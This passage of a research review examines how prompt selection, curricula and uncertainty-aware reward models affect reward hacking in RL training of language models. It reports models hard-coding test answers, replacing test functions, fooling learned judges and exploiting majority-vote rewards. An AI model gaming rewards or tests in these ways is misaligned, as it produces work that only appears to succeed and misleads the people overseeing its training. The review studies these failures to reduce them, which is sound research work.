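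This result is consistent with reward hacking starting early when the easiest prompts come first. In that experiment, the model still had to train on the hard prompts, only later and closer together, whereas the easy set provided solvable problems throughout training.

Deng and colleagues found that generating more rollouts per prompt can also make reward hacking begin earlier, presumably because the model discovers the exploit sooner. If one rollout in 1,000 uses the exploit, a step with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt has a 23% chance of containing at least one example. With 64 rollouts per prompt, the chance is 64%. The comparison is in training steps, though, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many samples as one with 16, so an earlier onset doesn't necessarily mean that the exploit spread after fewer samples.

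### How hacking spreads between prompts

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to estimate how much rewarding a hack on each prompt raises the hacking rate on other prompts, and ranked the prompts by this estimate. In the environment with visible examples, the top-ranked prompt is a problem about counting the ways to color a grid. The model's sampled answer returned the expected results for the three grid sizes in the examples and zero for everything else.

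Blatant hard-coding of this kind was at first much rarer than wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate training. Someone who counted the most common faults before training would therefore have focused on the wrong problem. However, the rankings are estimates from the simulator, and Deng and colleagues' real runs tested new prompt orders, not training without these prompts.

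If the estimates are right, the average error rate on selected prompts does not fully measure risk. A selector could choose mostly reliable prompts and still do harm by repeatedly choosing a few that teach a widely applicable trick.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds evidence that exploits carry over to new prompts. This 2026 paper trained a policy against a judge it could learn to fool, using either the full set of mathematics problems or a random 20% of them. The smaller set sped up training but widened the gap between training and validation scores. The gap grew much less when the policy was learning to convince the judge than when it was rewarded for correct answers. The paper concludes that convincing a judge generalizes more easily than solving mathematics problems. Concentrating training on a few prompts may therefore limit how well a policy learns mathematics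 more than how well it learns to exploit the judge.

### Keeping the prompts with the lowest scores

The coding experiments suggest that hard prompts encourage hacking. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained much larger models, with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters, on a mixture of mathematics, code, creative writing and other tasks.

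The researchers first added five million new prompts to an existing set of one million, but this brought no improvement. The model's test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined. To find out why, they looked at the rewards on the new prompts.

Their reward system has two main parts. Verifiers check responses to some tasks directly, for example by running code. For other tasks, a generative reward model, which is a language model trained to compare answers, scores the policy's response against a reference. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, it is the best of several responses from an earlier version of the policy, chosen by a conventional reward model. A score of 0.5 means the response is as good as the reference.

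About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean the policy was already beating the references if the scores were accurate. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. Hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

Their selection method, Pre-PPO, therefore keeps only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and adds them to the original million. It first normalizes scores within each task type so that a type with generally low scores doesn't fill the selection. Shen and colleagues argue that these prompts are harder for the policy to learn from and less prone to hacking.

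With the smaller model, Pre-PPO performed about as well as training on the original prompts for the first 2,000 steps. It then kept improving until step 4,000, while performance on the original prompts levelled off. With the larger model, Pre-PPO raised the average score on a difficult test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Also putting coding and mathematics prompts early in training raised the score to 35.4. Human raters gave the combined method a higher score too, 67.6 against 64.4 for the original training.

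Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse. This supports the idea that higher-scoring prompts do harm, since it rules out a simple benefit from having more data. A comparison with a random 10% of the new prompts would be stronger evidence, but the ablations vary only the number of low-scoring prompts kept.

The harm seems to come mainly from tasks without a known correct answer. Performance on tasks with verifiers improved throughout training. On tasks scored by the generative reward model, performance improved until about step 2,800 if the reference was a known answer and until about step 2,100 if it was not. Returning the discarded mathematics and logic prompts to training helped slightly.

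Shen and colleagues also measured how much the wording of the policy's responses to each prompt varied. On creative tasks, the prompts that Pre-PPO discarded tended to have the most varied responses. Without known answers, the reward model gave more varied responses more widely spread scores. Pre-PPO therefore probably discarded many creative prompts that a selector based on high reward variance would choose, and the results improved. This is some of the closest evidence on learned rewards, but it is indirect. It combines average trends across groups of prompts, and Shen and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to preserving variety in the policy's responses.

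### When low-scoring prompts train worse

In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) also ranked prompts by reward and found that the lowest-scoring ones were the least useful. They sampled ten responses to each of about 61,000 prompts, scored them with a learned reward model and treated a low average score as a sign of difficulty. They then trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. The reward did not depend on reference answers.

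The table compares the hardest quarter of the prompts with equally large random samples from the rest, using length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts still helped every model, but they helped the first two less than easier prompts did. The gap almost disappeared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest of the three, which suggests that the problem lies partly in what a model can learn.

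Removing hard prompts also gave better results than training on the full set. With the hardest 30% removed, Tulu's win rate rose from 34.4% to 36.9%, while removing a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%, so the choice of prompts mattered, not just their number. But the cut-off was the best of several tried on AlpacaEval 2, which makes the gain there look larger. On Arena-Hard, removing hard prompts beat the full set by only 0.6 points. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard did not help, with a win rate of 33.8%.

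Xiao and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the policy can't produce good responses to hard prompts, so even the best of five is a poor example. They tried choosing from 20 responses instead of five, and taking the preferred responses from a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither change improved the corrected win rate by more than a fraction of a point, and some versions lowered it.

A low average reward may not always mean that a prompt is difficult. Scores on different prompts aren't directly comparable, and a reward model may give lower scores to some kinds of prompt regardless of difficulty. Xiao and colleagues found that a second reward model ranked the prompts similarly. This makes it less likely that the differences are arbitrary, but both models could still score the same kinds of prompt lower. Their experiment also didn't measure reward hacking, so the weaker results could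 have other causes.

### What makes a prompt hard?

These experiments use different definitions of difficulty and different rewards.

| Experiment | A prompt is hard if | Source of the reward | Effect of harder prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | the untrained policy rarely solves it | tests the policy can replace | earlier hacking when they are concentrated late |
| Wong and colleagues | the untrained policy rarely solves it | tests the policy can replace | more hacking, and sooner |
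| Shen and colleagues | responses score low against a reference | verifiers and a comparison model | better results |
| Xiao and colleagues | responses have a low average score | a learned reward model without references | worse results for two of three models |

The first three are compatible if what matters is where the high rewards come from. In the coding environments, the exploit works on every problem, so the only other source of high reward is honest success, which is rare on hard problems. Pre-PPO measures difficulty with the flawed reward. A high score often means that the policy has already found an exploit for that prompt. Selecting low-scoring prompts, where the policy may not have found one, therefore removes prompts where hacking already earns a high reward.

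If this reading is right, Pre-PPO would be less useful against a loophole that the policy hasn't discovered yet. In the coding environments, the problems that get low rewards before training are the ones the policy can't solve, and an exploit would later face the least competition from correct solutions on those problems.

The fourth result may depend more on the policy's ability than on the reward, because the gap closed for a stronger model. Shen and colleagues used much larger models, which could perhaps learn from prompts that an 8-billion-parameter model could not. They also had known answers for many hard reasoning tasks, whereas Xiao and colleagues used a learned reward model throughout.

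The difficulty of the exploit also matters. Replacing a test function is equally easy for every problem, but other exploits require some skill. Roth and colleagues found that finished models usually cheat more on harder games, while *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that, after training, models hacked less on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval benchmark. The paper suggests that harder problems also make hacks more difficult to carry out.

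### Curricula that respond to hacking

A curriculum can also drop tasks during training if they seem faulty. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a curriculum for training models to produce designs. It raises the difficulty of a group of tasks when the success rate is above about 50% and lowers it when the rate is below. It also tracks a second score, from an expert or from a judge that plays no part in training. If the training reward rises for a set number of steps while the second score stays flat, the system stops using those tasks until a person reviews them.

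This check targets a weakness of selecting by pass rate, which doesn't show whether successes are honest. But a second judge is a weaker safeguard than an expert, because answers that fool the first judge may also fool the second, as in Zhou's experiment.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) changes the criteria instead of the prompts. It trains Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the same model to compare pairs of stories. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the reward weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so the policy has limited time to exploit any one of them.

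When the policy trained on a fixed rubric, its win rate against the original model levelled off at 55–65%, although its training reward kept rising. With the changing rubric, the win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300. Human raters preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The fixed-rubric version also scored stories one at a time instead of in pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the rubric. Motwani and colleagues report that their method also beat baselines without a curriculum.

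### Selection with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of selection by adding known errors to the rewards and comparing different ways of choosing prompts. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It calls a wrong label active if the policy sometimes produces it as an answer, and inactive if the policy never does. Active labels reward wrong answers. No rollout matches an inactive label, so every rollout gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing.

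They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, half of them with wrong labels. One of their methods selects prompts with a small loss, a common way to avoid wrong labels in ordinary supervised learning. The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Prompts used | Inactive wrong labels | Active wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| Random selection | 38.0 | 34.8 |
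| Small-loss selection | 36.6 | 18.1 |

The untrained model scored 24.8, so small-loss selection with active errors made it worse than no training. Small-loss selection did no harm when the wrong labels were inactive, and training on every prompt with active wrong labels still raised the score to 35.5, about the same as with inactive ones. The damage therefore came from combining a selection rule with errors that affect what the model learns, as with the mislabelled photographs.

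This is direct evidence that, when some rewards are wrong, selection can turn a gain from training into a collapse. But selecting for small loss is almost the opposite of selecting for high reward variance. Yang and colleagues explain that a small loss often means the rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, and selectors for reward variance avoid exactly those prompts. Their explanation for the poor result, that the model learns little from such prompts, doesn't account for the large difference between the two columns. Perhaps small-loss selection favoured prompts on which most rollouts had already settled on the wrong label, but we can't confirm this from the scores alone.

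Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a filter that is much closer to selection by variance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes. They first cleaned the set, because at least 16% of the labels that earlier researchers had treated as wrong were correct.

With half of the labels wrong, none of five alternatives to ordinary GRPO beat it by more than 2 points on all benchmarks at once, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. Two of the five, DAPO and a version of truncated importance sampling, discard groups with equal rewards. Discarding these groups therefore didn't repair the damage from wrong labels or visibly add to it, although both methods also changed other parts of training, which could have hidden a small effect.

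Such a filter might make little difference because it removes only prompts that already have no effect on the policy. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 prompts have correct labels and mixed rewards, 100 have active wrong labels and mixed rewards, and the other 500 have equal rewards. The last 500 have zero advantage, so misleading prompts make up a fifth of those that affect the policy, with or without the filter. Filtering gives training more useful updates per batch, but it also adds harmful ones in the same proportion.

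A selector that ranks the remaining prompts can change that proportion. When Zhu and Kang trained only on wrong labels, the average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, because the wrong labels matched the model's most frequent mistakes. If the correct answers to some hard problems appeared in 20% of rollouts, wrong labels of this kind might appear in about 50%. The reward variance would rise from 0.16 to 0.25, and a selector would favour the mislabelled problems. On easier problems, the same shift could raise the pass rate above one half and make the selector avoid them.

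No experiment described here trains the same policy with and without selection by variance, both on a reward that the policy can exploit and on the same reward with the exploit removed. Ye and colleagues compared variance with other weights for eva but had no measure of true reward, and Li and colleagues repaired invalid questions without testing an unselected set. The coding environments would suit such an experiment. Wong and colleagues have released theirs and also trained in a version without the loophole. Deng and colleagues report an average of 49 GPU hours for a run of the 4-billion-parameter model. At that rate, ten runs of each of the four combinations would take about 2,000 GPU hours.

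Testing the reliability claim might not require new training. Deng and colleagues recorded the reward and behaviour of every rollout at each step and plan to release these records. Researchers could use them to calculate the reward variance of each prompt in a batch and check whether cheating accounts for a larger share of the rewarded rollouts on high-variance prompts than on the rest.

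## Can uncertainty-aware reward models steer selection away from errors?

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, so a selector can't distinguish a wide gap that reflects a real difference in quality from one caused by scoring errors. An uncertainty-aware reward model also estimates how far off each score might be, so a selector could favour prompts where the scores differ widely and are probably right.

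*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a concise, useful response a score of 8 and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords a score of 20. The four scores average 9, so GRPO gives the useful response an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. The score of 20 doesn't show that the reward model is unreliable on responses like the long one.

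### Three ways to estimate uncertainty

The most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same preferences and measure how much their scores differ. The models should agree where the data determine a score, but elsewhere each generalises in its own way, as the 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues did. Training full copies takes a lot of compute, so many developers train several small output heads or adapters (sets of added parameters) on one shared language model.

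A Bayesian reward model keeps a probability distribution over some of its parameters, usually those of the last layer or an adapter. In the last-layer version, a fixed language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where the matrix H summarizes how the preferred and rejected responses in the training data differed. The uncertainty is large when z points in a direction in which those responses rarely differed.

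The third method adds a second output to the reward model, so it predicts a standard deviation for each reward as well as a mean. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) link this design mainly to disagreement among people, and link Bayesian reward models to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data.

Ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty can look alike. Suppose three reward models estimate the chance that people prefer one response to another. On a question of taste, all three estimate 50%. On an unfamiliar legal question, they estimate 95%, 50% and 5%. The average is 50% both times, but more labels would settle only the legal question. *AERO* (2026), a method for deciding which comparisons to label, separates the two cases with two measures. The average entropy of the estimates, which indicates ambiguity, is 1 bit for the question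 of taste and 0.52 bits for the legal one. The variance between the models, which indicates epistemic uncertainty, is 0 for the question of taste and 0.135 for the legal one.

### How good are the estimates?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four types of uncertainty-aware reward model: two kinds of ensemble, one with a Bayesian last layer, and one that randomly switches off parts of a single network to imitate an ensemble. It trains them on three preference datasets and tests them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. A prediction counts as confident if the plausible ranges for the two responses' rewards don't overlap. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

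The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small heads did better on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods did much better on top of a language model already trained to predict preferences than on top of a general one, which most earlier work had used.

In the calibration tests, predicted preference probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the upper and lower bounds by less than 0.01. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the measure counts only bounds that fall on the wrong side of the observed frequency, so a reward model that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score.

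Pan and colleagues tested whether a reward model is more accurate where it is more confident. Their method predicts a range for each reward and uses held-out data to adjust its width. They measured the squared error on the half of the test examples with the narrowest ranges.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
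| Ensemble, most confident half | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Pan and colleagues, most confident half | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Confidence is therefore informative, at least on data like the training data. But these errors include differences between prompts, which group-relative training ignores. Landesberg's judge agreed much less with the reference scores when only differences within a prompt counted, and confidence estimates may become less informative too. Pan and colleagues warn that their ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the data used to set them.

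### Turning uncertainty into a lower reward

Most developers use uncertainty to penalize responses rather than to choose prompts. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) traces three common rules for combining the scores of an ensemble to Coste and colleagues (2023). One averages the scores, one takes the lowest, and one subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from the average. Coste and colleagues found that the two cautious rules, the second and third, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions that year, but found that the members of an ensemble can share failures.

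Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions of one formula:

cautious reward = −β × log(mean(e^(−r/β)))

The formula takes the mean over the scores r that the ensemble gives a response, and β sets the degree of caution. As β falls from very large values toward zero, the result moves from the average score to the lowest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the average score minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

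Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 4 and the other two score it 0. The average is 3.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Cautious reward | Average minus variance / 2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −1.92 |

When the level of caution is high, the variance rule gives a reward below the score of every model in the ensemble, because the scores are far from normally distributed. The analysis is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule trains the best policy.

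### Does the penalty reduce reward hacking?

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared several of these rules in training. Their reward model, PURM, predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. It treats a response as uncertain if this distribution overlaps heavily with those of other responses, and subtracts ten times the average overlap from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. Before PPO, Qwen2.5-3B won 14.6% of the time.

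| Reward | Step with the highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, average | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five models, average minus variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but barely changed the peak. PURM delayed the decline and also raised the peak, although the comparison lists one result per method with no error bars, and taking the highest of many measurements favours runs that fluctuate. Without its uncertainty penalty, PURM performed about as well as an ordinary reward model, and with a penalty five times as large, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

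Another weakness of PURM's uncertainty measure is that it falls as a response's mean score moves away from the others, even if the spread of its scores stays the same. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means are equal, but only 0.14 if their means are four points apart. If typical responses score around zero, an equally uncertain response that scores 4 would lose about 1.4 points, instead of the 10 it would lose if it scored zero. Fu and colleagues found training riskiest at unusually high scores, so the penalty could be weakest where it is most needed.

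In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) leave the reward unchanged and strengthen the penalty for drifting from the original policy on responses with uncertain rewards. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, using an ensemble of ten reward models, and scored the resulting policies with a larger reward model. With this method, 5% of policies ended up worse than the original, compared with 29% under ordinary PPO. Average reward did not differ significantly (0.34 against 0.31 with ordinary PPO). The experiment did not measure reward hacking directly.

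They repeated the experiment with language models as judges, each of which gave a range of plausible scores. The share of worse policies fell by 5 to 29 percentage points in all six combinations of policy and judge. These results are weaker evidence because the "true" reward was the midpoint of the judge's own range. The drift penalty was also stronger than in ordinary PPO whenever the range was wider than about 3.5 points on the 100-point scale. Some of the added safety may therefore have come from the policies changing less, regardless of how accurate the uncertainty estimates were.

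### Why penalizing responses does not choose prompts

If a reward model is equally uncertain about every response to a prompt, the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount. This changes neither the advantages nor the reward variance, so the policy learns as much from the prompt as it would without the penalty, and a selector is just as likely to pick it.

An uncertainty penalty can even make a selector more likely to choose a prompt with an uncertain response. If two responses both score 5 but only one is uncertain, a 3-point penalty creates a gap between them. A selector that favors large gaps in penalized reward will then rank the prompt higher because of the uncertainty. The policy learns to avoid the uncertain response, which may be what the developer wants, but the prompt was selected without any evidence that the responses differ in quality.

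Pan and colleagues' method for GRPO comes closer to what a selector needs. It subtracts the average noise variance from the reward variance within a group, in the same way as the variance decomposition above, and calls the remainder the signal. It then shrinks each rollout's advantage according to that rollout's own noise. If all rollouts of a prompt are equally noisy, their formula simplifies to

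new advantage = GRPO advantage × √(signal variance / reward variance)

The factor is 0.96 on the earlier prompt A, where real differences in quality made up 92% of the variance, and 0.24 on prompt B, where they made up 6%. The method therefore reduces the weight of unreliable prompts, even though Pan and colleagues present it as a way to reweight responses. The same quantity could be used to rank prompts before training. Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they measure only prediction error on existing data, so its effect on a policy remains unknown.

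### Uncertainty about a difference

The advantage depends on differences between responses, so a selector needs to know how certain those differences are. The uncertainty of individual scores can be badly misleading. Suppose three reward models score two responses to a new prompt A:

| | First response | Second response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
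| Model 3 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

The scores for each response have a standard deviation of more than 3 across the models, but the gaps have one of only 0.16. The models disagree about how generous to be and agree about which response is better. Across the models,

Var(r₁ − r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) − 2 Cov(r₁, r₂)

The covariance term removes the uncertainty that the two scores share. Without it, we would estimate the standard deviation of the gap at 4.5 and discard a good prompt.

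Several existing methods make this mistake or have to work around it. PURM's training formula adds the variances of the two responses as if they were independent. *RewardUQ* notes that arbitrary offsets can inflate the spread of an ensemble, so it trains the two rewards in each pair to add up to about zero. A Bayesian last layer can avoid the mistake by using z₁ − z₂ in place of z in the formula for u, which cancels anything the two responses share, such as the topic of the prompt. *AERO* also works with differences, measuring how much the models disagree about the preference between two responses.

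On a second prompt, B, the same three models give gaps of 3.0, −0.5 and 0.5:

| Prompt | Gaps | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| B | 3.0, −0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.47 | −0.47 |

A selector that uses only the first model picks B, because 3.0 is larger than 1.0. The average of the three models can't separate the prompts. Subtracting one standard deviation puts A clearly ahead. (Dividing by two instead of three in the standard deviation, as *RewardUQ* does, gives 0.80 and −0.80.)

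Every model must subtract the second response's score from the first's. If each gap were instead the model's own highest score minus its lowest, as in eva, which uses a single reward model, the gaps on B would be 3.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The cautious score would rise to 0.15, because the gaps would no longer show that the second model scores the other response higher.

Three models are also too few to give a dependable estimate. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of an estimated variance at √(2/(K − 1)) for K models, which is 71% for five and 100% for three. Suppose the gap on some prompt varies between reward models with a standard deviation of 1.5. Three models will still agree as closely as they do on A about 2% of the time by chance, so a selector that searches 10,000 such prompts would find around 180 that look reliable.

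### When every model makes the same mistake

On a third prompt, C, the first response is long, padded and slightly worse than the second, with a true gap of −0.5. All three reward models learned from labels that favoured long answers, so they give gaps of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. The average minus the standard deviation is 1.92, so C ranks well above A. Training then teaches the policy to prefer the padded response.

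More models wouldn't help if they all learned from the same labels. A Bayesian reward model can also become confident in a bias if it sees many comparisons that consistently share it. Banerjee and colleagues' theory doesn't cover these systematic errors, because it assumes that each score is the true reward plus independent random error. Zhou's experiment showed that judges from different model families can share errors too.

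Removing uncertain prompts also changes which kinds of errors remain. Suppose that of 100 prompts with large gaps, 60 reflect real differences in quality, 30 reflect errors in one model and 10 reflect errors in all of them. A selector that drops the 30 reduces the share of misleading prompts from 40% to 14%, but all the models share every remaining error. Shared errors are more likely to follow a simple pattern, such as length or format, that a policy can learn to exploit, so the harm may fall by less than the error rate.

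### Choosing prompts the reward model can judge

Current selectors mostly rely on information other than reward model uncertainty. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) classifies them by signals such as past rewards, reward variance and estimated success rates. Some track uncertainty about how often the policy succeeds, but not about whether the reward is right.

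*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt selector that accounts for the reliability of preferences. Graders disagreed on 20–30% of a sample of preference data, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. Apple therefore trained a separate reward model, used only for choosing prompts, to predict whether a prompt's labels would be consistent, for example whether the preferred response would also have the higher predicted helpfulness. The selector groups prompts by meaning and takes those with the most consistent predicted labels from each group.

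Compared with Apple's previous set of text prompts, the new set raised results by 4% on Arena-Hard and 7% on AlpacaEval. Human satisfaction rose by 1.3–2.0%, depending on the region. These gains are encouraging, but the two sets may differ in other ways, so a random sample from the same pool would have been a better comparison. The selector also targets prompts on which people's labels conflict, rather than prompts with too little training data. It would probably keep prompt C, because biased graders can still be consistent.

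Other developers exclude whole categories of prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so its developers used only prompts from the reward model's preference data. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts after finding that mathematics prompts scored by the reward model lowered the result on AIME 2025 by 2%. *Rufus-Air* (2026) excluded instruction-following and agentic prompts from this stage because the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints.

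These reports support the idea that unfamiliar prompts are a risk, and they show that a developer can act on that risk without estimating uncertainty for each prompt. It isn't clear that the estimates would have flagged these categories. Sun and colleagues tested mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. PURM was more uncertain on these than on ordinary chat, but an ensemble of five reward models was about equally uncertain on all of them, including ordinary chat.

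If the reward comes from a majority vote, agreement among the answers can indicate how reliable it is. *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives each prompt a weight that rises with the share of answers that match the most common one, the opposite of R-Zero's preference for even splits. It calculates the weights once, from a frozen copy of the original policy, so that overconfidence developed during training can't raise them. Fixed weights worked better than weights updated during training.

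### Starting where the policy is confident

*VI-CuRL* (Cai and Sugiyama, 2026) uses the policy's confidence instead of the reward model's. It measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens and averages this over the policy's answers to a prompt. A lower average counts as higher confidence. Training begins with roughly the fifth of each batch on which the policy is most confident, and the share rises steadily until it includes every prompt.

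The aim is to reduce noise in the updates. When training used about a fifth of the prompts, gradient variance was 20–45% lower than with the full batch. Cai and Sugiyama also prove that the training objective approaches the ordinary one as the share of prompts used approaches 100%, even if the confidence estimates are inaccurate. This guarantee concerns the measured reward, so it does not protect against errors in that reward.

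They compared their method with VCRL, a curriculum based on reward variance, using a rule-based checker as the reward. They also ran it with majority votes and compared it with TTRL, which uses the same votes without a curriculum. The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, over five seeds, were:

| Policy | Untrained | Checker, no curriculum | Checker, VCRL | Checker, VI-CuRL | Votes, TTRL | Votes, VI-CuRL |
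|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 31.1 | 34.6 | 0.1 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 55.7 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 43.4 |

When the checker provided the reward, selecting prompts by reward variance did worse than using no curriculum on three of the four models. Reward errors probably don't explain this, because the checker compared answers with a key. The result is another sign that high reward variance doesn't always make a prompt useful.

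When majority votes served as labels, starting from confident prompts prevented a collapse on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and turned a small loss into a gain on the DeepSeek model. A plausible reason is that a confident policy's answers agree more often and its votes are more often right. But label accuracy can't fully explain the results, since the DeepSeek model scored higher with votes than with the answer key.

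A model can also be confident in a wrong answer. The model that learned to answer "1" to nearly every question would look highly confident, so this rule would favour the prompts on which it had learned the exploit. Because VI-CuRL recalculates confidence at every step, learning the exploit could increase the weight on those prompts as training continues. *RESTRAIN*'s fixed weights would avoid this particular feedback.

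### What caution costs

A cautious selector passes over prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, though the policy may have the most to learn from them. Suppose the three reward models give gaps of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 on a new kind of prompt. The average is 1.5, higher than on prompt A, and the standard deviation is 0.82. If the selector subtracts one standard deviation from the average, the new prompt scores 0.68 and A scores 0.84, so it chooses A. If it subtracts half a standard deviation, the new prompt scores 1.09 and A scores 0.92, so it chooses the new prompt. If the models' errors are independent, the new prompt is probably the better choice, since its expected gap is larger and all three models score the same response higher.

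How cautious to be depends on how the selected prompts will be used. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version of their formula in which uncertainty raises the reward instead of lowering it. For the first two prompts, a rule that adds one standard deviation gives 1.16 for A and 2.47 for B. This rule would be sensible for choosing prompts for people to label, but poor for choosing prompts for training against a fixed reward model.

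There is little direct evidence on how much useful training is lost by avoiding uncertain examples. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B learned more from correct mathematics solutions when another model had low confidence in them than when it had high confidence. This suggests that avoiding uncertainty can remove valuable material, but these solutions were known to be correct. With an imperfect reward model, some of the uncertain examples would be wrong.

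Avoiding uncertain prompts would most limit curriculum generators that write new ones. Eva's prompts became more complex with each round and moved away from the data its reward model was trained on. A strict limit on uncertainty would stop this drift, but it would also stop eva from producing the harder prompts it is designed to generate. Apple's approach of choosing the most reliable prompts within each neighbourhood is milder, because it still selects some prompts on an unfamiliar topic even if the reward model is less certain about all of them.

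## Can the selected prompts be used to repair the reward model?

If a selector keeps choosing prompts on which the reward model is wrong, a developer can use it to find those mistakes, have people label responses to the selected prompts, and retrain the reward model on the labels. This helps only if the reward model makes more errors on the selected prompts than on the rest. New labels would mostly confirm the reward model's ranking on the earlier prompt A, where the responses really differed in quality, but would correct far more of the ranking on prompt B, where errors caused most of the spread in scores. Variance alone can't separate the two kinds of prompt, so methods for deciding what to label use other signals.

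### Choosing which comparisons to label

In active preference learning, a developer asks people to compare the pairs of responses whose labels should improve the reward model the most, retrains the model, and repeats. Liu and colleagues treat this as an experimental design problem in which the developer must choose both the comparisons and the annotators within a fixed budget.

One common criterion, D-optimal design, has a simple form for a reward model with a Bayesian last layer. If p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first response, and u is the uncertainty about the gap between the two scores, the value of a label is

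log(1 + p(1 − p)u²)

Suppose u is 2 for two pairs. In one, the predicted scores are equal, so p is 0.5 and the label is worth 0.69. In the other, the first response leads by three points, so p is 0.95 and the label is worth only 0.17, because the answer seems nearly certain in advance. The criterion therefore favours close scores, while eva and similar selectors favour large gaps. It also gives low priority to confident mistakes, such as scoring a padded response three points too high, even though a label would reveal a serious error.

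The evidence on how many labels active selection saves is mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves that one adaptive method needs close to the minimum number of labels when preferences follow a logistic formula like Bradley–Terry. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection on simulated control tasks. With crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection.

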